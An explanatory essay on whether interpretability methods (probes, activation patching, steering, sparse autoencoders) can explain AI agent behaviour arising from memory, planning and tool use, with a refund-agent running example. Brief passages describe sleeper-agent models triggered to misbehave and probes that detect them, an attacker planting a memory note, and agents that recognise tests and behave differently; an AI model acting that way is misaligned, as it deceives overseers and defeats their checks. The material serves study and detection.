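# Can interpretability of model weights explain behaviour arising from memory, planning and tool use?

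## What an AI agent consists of, and how researchers look inside its model

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. A program gives the model text, and the model produces more text. If the new text contains an instruction, such as to look up a booking or run a command, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Companies use agents to write software and deal with customers.

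Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal numbers represent and which of them produce a given output. Most of its methods were developed to explain single outputs, such as why the network produced a particular next word. An agent's behaviour spans many outputs and depends on things outside the network, such as a file of notes from last week or a message from another agent. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) find current techniques limited for this reason. Some researchers go further and argue that parts of the network cannot explain agent behaviour at all. Evaluating that claim requires knowing fairly exactly what the network and the surrounding program each contribute to an agent.

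### The agent loop

The running example is an airline's customer-service agent. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that talk to customers, the agent books, changes and cancels flights and gives refunds under a written policy whose rules vary with fare class and membership tier. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the agent's tools in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, which include `get_reservation_details`, `cancel_reservation`, `send_certificate` and `transfer_to_human_agents`. In a sample conversation from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, more than 24 hours old and without insurance, because of a change of plan. The policy allows no refund for that, and the agent keeps refusing as the customer asks for 10%, then for a travel voucher, then gets angry.

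A conversation like this takes several calls to the model. On the first, the model reads the policy, the descriptions of its tools and the customer's message, and writes a request to run `get_reservation_details`. The text and software around the model, its scaffold, run the lookup and paste the booking record below the request. On the next call the model reads all of that, booking record included, and writes the refusal. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool request. Two lines capture it:

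aₜ ~ π(θ, cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = S(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here θ denotes the weights, the numbers that training fixed, and cₜ the context, everything the model reads at step t. The model uses both to compute the probability of each possible action, and the program samples one, aₜ. The observation, oₜ, is what the action returns, in this case the booking record. The scaffold, S, builds the next context. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of contexts, actions and observations.

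The model stores nothing between calls. Codex sends the conversation so far to the model again with every request, and Bolin describes these requests as fully stateless. The provider may reuse earlier computation for opening text that hasn't changed, which saves money without altering what the model has read. Memory, written plans, tools and other agents can therefore affect the model only through cₜ.

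Memory usually means a store outside the network. The scaffold searches it and copies a few entries into the context, such as a note that this customer received a goodwill voucher in March. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) expresses the agent's action as a function of the standing instructions, the observation and the retrieved memory, while the weights stay frozen. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) also describes memory as acting mainly through the prompt. The store changes as the agent works. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) represents these changes with a separate update equation and warns that one bad entry can pollute many later steps.

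A written plan reaches the model in the same way. In Codex, the model writes its plan using a tool named `update_plan`, and the plan comes back as text on the next call. Tool descriptions appear near the top of the context, and tool results appear further down. A message from another agent is also an observation. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses a formal scheme that gives every agent in a group its own observation and its own policy. In the two lines above, oₜ has to stand for all of these inputs, including memory entries.

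The division of labour between model and scaffold is less clean than two equations suggest. The agents in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) can archive or delete blocks of their own context; the program enforces a size limit, but the agent chooses what to remove. Once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in. Even a scaffold that only appends text will append the model's own earlier actions, so a good part of the context at step 50 results from the weights' computation at steps 1 to 49.

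### Weights and activations

A language model of the usual design, the transformer, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers, its residual stream, and each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write this for layer ℓ roughly as follows:

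h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which mostly carry information from one token's position to another's. They can carry a policy clause from several thousand tokens earlier to the last token before the refusal. The MLPs, small networks inside each layer, transform this information and often retrieve facts. The numbers h are activations, which exist only while the network processes a particular context and depend on both that context and the weights: h = h(θ, cₜ).

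In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared the weights to a program's binary file and the activations to the state of the computer's memory while the program runs. An airline that serves a thousand customers with one model uses the same weights for all of them, with different activations each time.

The question about agents is usually put in terms of weights, but most of the available evidence concerns activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that only a small amount of work tackles weights directly, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, see little progress in understanding how weights carry out computations. Their method splits the weights into many simple pieces. For any given input, only a few pieces matter, and the rest can be removed without changing the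 output. They could trace how the pieces interact, and they rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotion words. But the model had four layers and 67 million weights, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) says that methods of this type remain difficult to scale up, and tries to improve them by tying each piece of the weights to the activations it reads and writes.

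A researcher might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever the refund agent is about to refuse. The weights and the policy text in the context together produce this pattern, so it may vanish under a generous policy even though the weights have not changed. Finding the pattern therefore does not settle whether the refusal comes from the model or from the instructions. When two runs of the same model end differently, the difference must have come from the context or from the random draw of an action, because the weights are the same in both. The weights still determine how much a given change of context matters.

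### What each method can show

A network can hold information without using it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, when a model picked the wrong answer, a simple classifier could still read the right one from the final layer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. Similarly, an agent could grant a forbidden refund even though its activations encode the fact that the ticket is non-refundable. Each of the main methods gives evidence either that information is present or that the model uses it, but researchers often treat evidence of one as evidence of the other.

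A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could collect activations from many refund conversations, label each by whether the ticket was refundable, and train the probe to predict the labels. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. An inaccurate probe may simply be too weak to read information that is there. A probe that is too strong may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier review, describes this problem. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) rightly treats the distinction between available information and causal use as well established, though it is easy to forget when a probe's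 accuracy is high.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two contexts that differ in one respect, such as a booking record with a refundable ticket and the same record with a non-refundable one. During the second run, the researcher overwrites the activations at one place with those from the first. If the model then approves a refund it had refused, that place carries the information about whether the ticket is refundable. The size of the effect is the output score without the patch minus the score with it. The method works best when the two contexts match position by position, which is easy to arrange when one word in a booking record changes but hard when two runs diverged forty steps earlier.

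Ablation is a cruder method that replaces a component's activations with zeros or with their average, which removes the information they carried about this particular case. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of the behaviour that disappears after ablation. If the agent refuses 90 of 100 forbidden refunds before the ablation and only 27 after it, the score is 1 − 27/90, or 0.7. To test sufficiency, researchers ablate everything except the component and check whether the behaviour survives. A high necessity score is evidence that the model uses the component, and so is behaviour that survives the sufficiency test. A necessity score near zero is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because networks often have redundant routes to the same output. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, meaning a connected set of components, typically explains 60–80% of the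 variance in a behaviour.

In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or remove one, and observe how its behaviour changes. They can find a direction for refusal by averaging the activations over requests that the model refuses, then subtracting the average over matched requests that it grants. Adding a multiple of this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. A consistent shift shows that the direction can influence the behaviour. It is less certain that the model ordinarily relies on the direction, since steering may act through pathways the model doesn't normally use, and a direction found in one setting may fail in another.

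Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many features active at once. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. (A newer, related method, the natural language autoencoder, describes the activation in words instead of listing features.) An active feature shows at most that some information is present in the activation, and the feature's label is a guess. To show that the model uses that information, researchers have to ablate the feature or steer with it.

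Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) combined several of these tools in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took an existing truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized Google model, and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features that the probe weights most heavily with those that drive the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for equally large sets that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random sets. The probe therefore picked up some information that the model uses and a good deal that it doesn't, and ablating even the shared features left most answers unchanged.

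This research has mostly studied what models do over short spans of time. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. But a refusal to a customer runs to dozens of tokens, and the decision behind it may build up over several calls.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers who want to use a probe as an alarm report how well its scores separate bad cases from good ones. The AUROC measures this as the fraction of pairs, each with one bad case and one good case, in which the bad case scores higher. For example, a probe might score three runs of the refund agent that contain a forbidden refund 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean runs 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

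An alarm also needs a threshold. At 0.5, the probe catches two of the three bad runs, a recall of 67%, and flags one of the four clean runs, a false-alarm rate of 25%. At 0.8, there are no false alarms, but recall drops to 33%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so an airline can't use it to determine how the alarm will perform at the threshold the airline picks.

When forbidden behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. With 10 forbidden refunds in 10,000 conversations, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. If the detector instead checks every step of a run, with a 1% false-alarm rate per step and independent errors, a harmless run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting it off at least once.

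A probe can still score highly, as in a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Barez and colleagues describe. The experiment used "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt. The probe was a single direction, fitted on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It picked out triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the trigger shifting the activations so much that many directions would have separated the cases. The shift may not be as large in a model that wasn't trained to have a trigger.

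### Studying the system from outside

The other way to explain an agent is to study what surrounds the network without looking inside it. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) argues for explanations at this level, covering which tools an agent uses and how the record of its actions and their results affects what it does next.

The simplest method is to read the logs. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, used a language model to check complete trajectories, including runs of the τ-bench airline agent, for faults such as using a tool wrongly or losing track of the state of the task. The model was not told which runs had succeeded. Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and runs with this fault had a 49% lower chance of success. These labels can show where a particular run went wrong, which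 an average over many runs cannot. Like probe results, though, they do not establish causes, because a hard task could produce both the fault and the failure.

Experiments on the system get around this by changing one thing and running the agent again. A researcher can replace the note about the March voucher with one about an earlier refusal, remove the planning tool, or place the refund agent among colleagues who grant every request. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits an agent's policy into a part for the base model and a part for the scaffold, and holds the tools and environment fixed so that differences in behaviour can be attributed to one part or the other. The split works less well when the two interact, as when a note in memory changes how one model behaves but has no effect on another.

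In the notation above, swapping a memory changes cₜ, while patching an activation changes h but not cₜ. Researchers can use the same pair of runs for both, first swapping the memory to show that it changes the decision, then patching activations to look for where in the network it has that effect.

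## The dispute over whether components can explain agent behaviour

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that negotiation, coordination and deception rarely come from a language model alone. They say such behaviour appears once developers embed the model in a system with memory, planning and tools, and that it depends on the agent's history, its role and the other agents it meets. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but does not determine it. Their examples include agents in a simulated village that organised a Valentine's Day party, and agents that deceived one another and formed alliances in the game Werewolf.

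The paper conflates a practical claim with a claim of principle. The practical claim is that as models have grown, it has become hard to pinpoint the neurons or other components that trigger a behaviour. Better tools could change that. The claim of principle is that the behaviour depends partly on things outside the model, so even complete knowledge of the model would not be enough to explain it.

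Zhang and colleagues support their position with a survey of behavioural studies. They do not test internal methods on negotiation or deception to show where those methods fail. Their survey also contains evidence that the model matters a good deal. In one set of tests of economic rationality, for instance, models with fewer than 40 billion weights mostly guessed.

Zhang and colleagues contrast a model-centric view, in which models are fixed functions that researchers can analyse, with a behavioural view, in which agents are dynamic and depend on context. Both descriptions are true of the same agent, because the function π(θ, ·) in the agent loop stays fixed while the contexts it receives keep changing. Zhang and colleagues call their approach a complement to work on model internals, which is a much weaker position than saying that such work can't explain agents.

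### From machine behaviour to system-level interpretability

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which predates language-model agents, proposed that scientists study algorithms as ethologists study animals, by observing them and experimenting on them in the settings where they operate. It adopted the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquired it, what function it serves and how it evolved. A full account of a bird's song, for example, includes both what the bird learned and the history of its species. Interpretability addresses the question of mechanism, and Rahwan and colleagues expected that answering it would require more interpretability work. But they also held that a mechanism depends on both the algorithm and its environment. How a driverless car changes lanes depends partly on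 its driving policy and partly on how well its sensors work and how quickly its steering responds.

They studied machines from outside partly because companies kept their code secret, so outsiders could often see only inputs and outputs. *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, an earlier Nautilus essay by members of the same group, also made this point and added that nobody certifies people as good by scanning their brains. The secrecy argument doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, but that model's behaviour still depends on its environment.

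Zhu and colleagues give the most detailed account of the problems with component-level explanation of agents. One method they criticise is SHAP, which is widely used to divide credit among a model's inputs. SHAP averages the difference each input makes over all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs. If researchers apply it to an agent's modules, most of the combinations make no sense, because the planner has nothing to plan with when perception is removed. Suppose the refund agent needs all three of its model, policy text and booking lookup to reach a correct refusal. SHAP then gives each of them a third of the credit. That result would be the same for every successful run, and it wouldn't help anyone find out why a particular run went wrong.

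Zhu and colleagues also describe errors that become visible only several steps after they occur. An agent that misreads something at step t may reason under the wrong constraints at t+2, choose the wrong tool at t+4 and visibly fail only at t+7. An explanation of the action at t+7 can be correct and still miss the original misreading. They conclude that explanations of the separate components, even taken together, do not explain the system's failure.

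I think these objections hold against adding up scores for separate parts, but they are weaker against activation patching, which compares two complete runs and never requires running an agent without a planner. When an error appears some steps after its cause, it is hard to know which step to patch, so a researcher would probably start with the logs, as Chaduvula and colleagues do.

Most of the same team then proposed a remedy in *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Their framework, ATLIS, has five layers of analysis across five stages of deployment. Lightweight monitoring of behaviour runs all the time, and an incident triggers more intensive analysis. In their illustration, a medical system's referrals to palliative care begin to diverge. Monitoring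 flags the drift, deeper analysis traces it to how the system weights its memories and hands over work, and the case goes to a clinician. The team says that model-centric methods would miss this because no single output is at fault. The example is not an experiment, so it does not show how often such a diagnosis would succeed. Although ATLIS focuses on the whole system, one of its layers is circuit analysis, which examines the inside of the model.

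Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make a different complaint, about benchmark scores, in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and one by threats, and a score that records only the discount is the same for both. Let M be the score and φ a property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two policies have M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test is a further measurement B, computed from the agent's trajectories, that differs whenever φ does. In one of their examples, which is similar to the refund agent, a customer-service agent that asks questions and one that hands out refunds at once may get equal satisfaction ratings. To separate them, a tester can vary the difficulty of the complaint and count the turns in each conversation. If an agent's conversations stay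 the same length as the difficulty changes, it is probably following a script.

Two agents may behave identically in every environment a tester tries, one because it applies the policy and the other because it has recognised a test. In that case, their trajectories will not distinguish them either. Cherep and colleagues see interpretability as a complement to behavioural testing, with behavioural tests used to find a pattern and internal analysis used to find out how the network implements it. But they think it is hard to turn internal findings into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments.

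### The case for looking inside

In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) start from nearly the same premise as Zhang and colleagues but recommend the opposite. They agree that failures in groups of agents arise from interactions between the agents, and that examining each agent in isolation cannot explain them. Behavioural studies have documented many such failures, but Lee and colleagues think these studies have not explained why the failures happen. They propose tracing information through the agents' networks to look for attention heads that copy harmful content from another agent's message, and for layers that strengthen or suppress a dissenting view.

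They discuss two failures in particular. In toxic agreement, agents repeat and amplify each other's harmful statements. In groupthink, agents give up views they would have kept on their own. In an example scenario, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum and drift towards exclusion. The cause is an attention head in one agent that copies the last harmful word from the other's message. A steering vector that weakens the copying, applied only in the relevant contexts, stops the drift. Researchers would record each finding on a "mechanism card", listing the components, the evidence that they cause the behaviour, testable predictions, places to intervene and validation results. They could then fine-tune only the heads listed on the card.

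This is a programme of research, and the forum example shows what success would look like. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that analysing large populations of agents would require a lot of computation, and that findings may not carry over to other systems or tasks. They overstate their case when they say that researchers cannot distinguish correlation from causation without understanding mechanisms. An experimenter can establish that another agent's message causes a change by randomly assigning agents to read it or not, without examining the network's internals. The experiment doesn't show how the message has its effect, and therefore doesn't show which other messages are likely to do the same.

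The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. They still disagree about whether facts about the network can ever explain what an agent did.

### Identical weights

Suppose two copies of the refund agent have the same weights, but only one has a note in its memory that the customer received a goodwill voucher in March. When that customer asks both for another voucher, the copy with the note refuses and the other agrees. Because the weights are the same in both copies, they cannot account for the difference.

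This argument is sound once the experimenter has run each copy many times and compared rates, to rule out luck in the sampling. But the conclusion is narrower than it looks. Suppose the experimenter repeats the comparison with a second model and gets these invented refusal rates:

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% |

The note accounts for the whole difference of 60 percentage points within model A, but it makes no difference to model B. A note of this kind affects model A because of model A's weights. Comparing twins of model A could never reveal this, since twins have the same weights by construction.

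The argument also does not apply to activations, which differ between the twins as soon as one of them reads the note. So even if the weights cannot explain the difference, something inside the network still might.

*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) turns the comparison into a diagnostic rule called layer attribution. A researcher varies the agent's role, prompt, objectives and constraints. If a pattern persists throughout, it suggests a source in the "foundational" layer, which includes the model's architecture and representations. If the pattern shifts, it suggests a source in the agent's surroundings. The rule is useful as a first pass, but a persistent pattern may come from a part of the scaffold that the researcher didn't vary, and a pattern that shifts, like model A's refusals, may also depend on the weights. The framework allows for sources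 that interact, but its boundary between the layers is unclear. It lists memory systems, including the context window, as foundational but counts memory states among the surroundings, so the note about the March voucher could belong to either layer.

### Forward passes

A forward pass is one run of a context through the network's layers, which yields probabilities for the next token. Leaving aside some details, the last step is

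p = softmax(W · h(L))

where h(L) stands for the final layer's activations and W for a fixed set of weights. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If two contexts give the same h(L), they give the same probabilities. So if the voucher note makes a refusal more likely, it must have changed the activations at one or more tokens. The same goes for a plan, a tool result or another agent's threat. Lee and colleagues rely on something like this when they say that internal representations causally determine a model's outputs.

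The argument guarantees that a trace exists, but it may be unreadable in practice because the change may be spread thinly over thousands of components. The argument also doesn't cover what happens after the model acts. Whether a refund reaches the customer's account depends on the airline's software, and whether a group of agents reaches agreement depends partly on who reads whose messages.

Even a perfect reading of the trace would also not show how a note got into an agent's context. Suppose three refund agents have exactly the same context, including the voucher note. The scaffold retrieved the right note for the first agent, a bug copied it from a different customer's file for the second, and an attacker planted it for the third. The three networks compute the same activations, so no method that reads them could tell the cases apart. If an agent wrote the note itself, activations from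 the call in March might help explain why, but few people would have saved them.

### Which difference needs explaining

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different contrasts. The question "Why did this agent refuse?" is incomplete until someone specifies what the refusal is being compared with. This agent refused when its twin agreed because only this agent had the note. Explaining why a context containing the note leads this model to refuse instead of agreeing requires describing what the network does with the note. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes mechanistic explanation as looking back to a thing's causes and inward to the organised capacities of its parts. For a single action by an agent, the causes are mostly the scaffold and the earlier steps of the run, and the parts are those of the network.

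The accounts can still conflict. A researcher who studies the system might conclude that the agent refuses because it has learned of the earlier voucher. Another might find that the refusal depends on components that respond to any long customer record, whatever it contains. These accounts predict different behaviour when the agent is given an irrelevant note of the same length, so at least one of them is wrong.

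### Explaining a whole by its parts

Philosophers of science have long discussed when knowledge of parts explains a whole, mostly with biology in mind. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, is an early source. It describes a building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat evens out within each room in hours and across the whole building in days. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time it depends on them only in aggregate, through something like their average temperature.

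An agent has the short-term property because the scaffold does nothing to the network while it processes a given context. Researchers can therefore study one call on its own. Over many calls, however, the network's behaviour depends on the details of its surroundings, not just on their aggregate effect. Changing one digit in a booking record, for example, can turn a refusal into a refund. Even a complete account of each call would therefore leave much to work out about the run. Simon concluded more generally that someone who believes the parts determine the whole in principle may still have to study the whole in practice.

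The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* traces a line from Simon to Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), which describes two habits of scientists. Decomposition divides a system into functions and physical parts, and localisation assigns a function to a part. Bechtel and Richardson treated both as useful rules of thumb that sometimes fail, because both assume that nature comes in separable pieces. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemistry, takes up their challenge by examining how far knowledge of isolated parts explains the behaviour of a whole pathway. The equivalent worry for agents is that a component may do one thing in a short test prompt and something else forty steps into a run.

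Bechtel's *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations* (2007) explains mechanisms by their parts but also gives a fundamental role to organisation, which lets a mechanism engage with its environment as a unit. A commentary on his later work, *Comments on William Bechtel's "Looking down, around, and up"* (2009), adds that internal organisation may be so closely tied to external context that researchers have to consider the two together.

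In Carl Craver's account of mechanisms in neuroscience, a part of a mechanism must lie within the system, changing the part must change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does must change the part. Craver calls this two-way influence mutual manipulability. To test whether a component carries refusals, a researcher would ablate it and see whether the agent stops refusing, then bring about refusals by changing the policy text and see whether the component becomes active. A steering experiment alone shows only whether the component affects the agent's behaviour, and a probe shows, at best, only whether changes in behaviour affect the component.

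Memory entries can also meet the criterion. Changing the voucher note changes whether the agent refuses, and making the agent refuse changes what it writes to memory. If the agent is the model and scaffold together, its memory store is as much a part of the mechanism as an attention head. On this view, the claim that components cannot explain agent behaviour is plausible if "components" means only parts of the network, but much less plausible if it means all of the agent's parts and how they fit together.

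Disabling a component to see which behaviour fails can give a misleading picture of what the component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, an old and simple chip that engineers understand completely. In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, while losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three from loading. Some transistors disrupted only one game. Such a transistor performs a small operation that the game's program happens to need, so it would be wrong to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording concluded that many of the methods, used naively, did not produce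 a meaningful understanding of the chip, and they recommended testing such methods on systems where the right answer is known.

The chip resembles the twin agents in that it plays three games on the same hardware by running three programs. If removing an attention head stops refunds, that head may likewise just copy numbers from one place to another, which refunds happen to require.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) raises the further possibility that researchers might find a representation, manipulate it and measure its effect on behaviour without having any human concept for what it represents. Whether models contain many such representations is an open question. If they do, researchers could control some behaviour that they can't explain in words.

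### Three tests for the cases

These ideas suggest three tests for any proposed explanation of an agent's action. The tests apply to memory notes and messages as well as to attention heads.

In the manipulation test, a researcher changes the part and checks whether the behaviour changes, so an accurate probe alone is not enough to pass. The change should have a larger effect than a random change of the same size. It should also leave unrelated behaviour mostly intact, because breaking a part that all behaviour depends on would stop refunds too.

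A finding passes the trajectory test if it holds in real runs, where the agent has written much of its own context and can recover from a disturbance. Suppose steering makes the refund agent approve a voucher it should refuse. If the agent then rereads the policy and cancels the voucher two steps later, the steering changed an action but not the outcome. Researchers can check for this by intervening at one step, letting the run continue and scoring how it ends. Experiments on the scaffold that use short, artificial conversations need the same check.

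To pass the origin test, an explanation must show why the behaviour arose in this agent at this point in the run but not in a comparable case. An explanation that cites a feature driving refusals passes only if the researcher can also identify what activated the feature. If it was a note about a voucher, the researcher would next find out how the note got into the context. A bug may have copied it from another customer's file, in which case the airline should fix the lookup rather than the model.

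## Tool use: the decision to call a tool

Before the refund agent can look up a booking, its model has to write a tool request instead of a message to the customer. In many models, this choice depends on one token. Models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, open a tool request with a special marker. If that marker is the most probable first token, the model calls a tool. Otherwise, it replies in ordinary text. Activation patching works best on single tokens, so this is about the easiest of an agent's decisions to explain in terms of the model's components.

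### One verb and one vector

An agent's prompt contains hundreds of tokens of instructions, any of which might affect the decision to call a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for a small change that would flip this decision in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They found that changing one verb could flip it in coding tasks. Given a tool for writing files, the model calls it when the request begins "Save the function body in solve.py" but replies in text when "Save" becomes "Explore". They built 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in this verb, with an action verb such as "write" or "build" in one prompt and an analysis verb such as "discuss" or "review" in the other. They kept only pairs where the verb flipped the decision, so the contrast is cleaner than most that an agent would meet.

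They then copied the activation at one layer and position from the action run into the analysis run. In early layers, copying the activation at the verb produced a tool call. In later layers, copying the activation at the last prompt position, where the model predicts its first output token, had the same effect. At layer 24, copying that one activation produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt. A probe at the same position could distinguish the two kinds of request at layer 1, long before copying the activation there could produce a tool call.

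Next they averaged the difference between the two activations at layer 24 over 300 training pairs:

μ = mean(h_action − h_analysis)

On the 200 held-out pairs, adding μ to the analysis runs took the share of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the action runs took the share from 100% to 0%. Gong and colleagues also measured the marker's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. It averaged 32.28 on action prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts. Adding μ raised the lower score to 32.50, and subtracting μ reduced the higher one to 24.80. Dividing each shift by the original gap gives

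sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 7.39 / 7.17 ≈ 1.03

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 7.48 / 7.17 ≈ 1.04

A score of 1 would mean that the vector moved the logit as far as changing the verb does. Subtracting μ from an action run also moves the activation to roughly where an analysis verb would have put it, so this necessity score is not the same as the ablation score from Barez and colleagues.

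Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that the model relies on this direction. They swapped the outputs of the MLPs in layers 20 to 23 between the two runs, which raised the rate of tool calls on analysis prompts from 3% to 95%. They then restored the original activation at layer 24 along μ only, leaving the other changes in place, and the rate fell to 0%. When they instead restored everything except the part along μ, the model still called the tool 99.5% of the time.

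The computation that produces this compact state is spread widely through the network. One search for a circuit found 18 components that recovered the whole difference in score, but random sets of the same size recovered 98% of it. Another search needed 100,000 connections between components to recover 81%. Layer 24 seems to be a bottleneck for many routes, so finding it did not isolate a small module that controls whether the model calls a tool.

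### From paired prompts to real conversations

Gong and colleagues tested the same vector on conversations from the telecom part of τ²-bench, with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 available tools. They intervened at a single decision point in each conversation. Removing the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would otherwise have made, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have written text. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

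The direction therefore matters in real conversations, but the model still made almost two thirds of the calls after it was removed. Possibly the removal changed the marker's logit too little. It lowered the logit by 5.55 on average, compared with 7.48 in the coding prompts, and the marker's lead over other tokens may also be larger in real conversations. Or a long conversation may support the call through routes that μ doesn't capture, for example when the last tool result plainly requires a follow-up lookup. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but copying the whole activation from a matched conversation, as in the coding prompts, would help.

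A small shift in the logit is a less plausible explanation for the cases where adding μ failed. Adding μ raised the logit by 19.42 on average, more than twice the shift in the coding prompts, but 30% of the turns still began with text.

Results for the other six models, each with its own vector, vary a great deal:

| Model | Calls suppressed by removal | Text turns changed to calls by addition |
|---|---|---|
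| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

The low end of the range, 36.7%, is Qwen3-8B's result for removal. But no model exceeds 90% in both directions. Qwen3.5-4B rarely starts calling tools when the vector is added, even though Gong and colleagues derived its vector from telecom conversations rather than coding tasks.

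I think the 100% figures apply to contexts in which one verb decides whether the model calls a tool. In those contexts, the activation at layer 24 almost completely determines the decision. In a real run, it strongly influences the decision, but other parts of the context can outweigh it. These experiments also score only the first token after the intervention. If the refund agent skipped a lookup and then made it on the next call, the intervention would still count as a success, so the finding has not passed the trajectory test.

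### What the surrounding text contributes

The scaffold in the coding prompts consists of role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template for formatting a tool call. Gong and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold and measured the average probability that Qwen3-8B would start a tool call. They used both analysis verbs and neutral ones, such as "consider" and "handle".

| Parts of the scaffold present | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
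|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| No format template | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 |
| No tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The format template creates the tendency to call a tool. With only the template present, the model calls one almost regardless of the verb. Adding the tool description makes the model sensitive to wording, although part of this effect comes from the extra length, since neutral filler of the same length gave probabilities of 0.731 and 0.155. The prompt must also contain a relevant task, as greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls even with the full scaffold.

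Changing the tool can reverse a verb's effect. When the tool changed from `write_file` to `submit_review`, the call rate rose from 4% to 100% for requests with "review" and fell from 100% to 34% for requests with "write". So the state at layer 24 depends on whether the available tool can do what the user asked, not just on whether the verb is an action verb.

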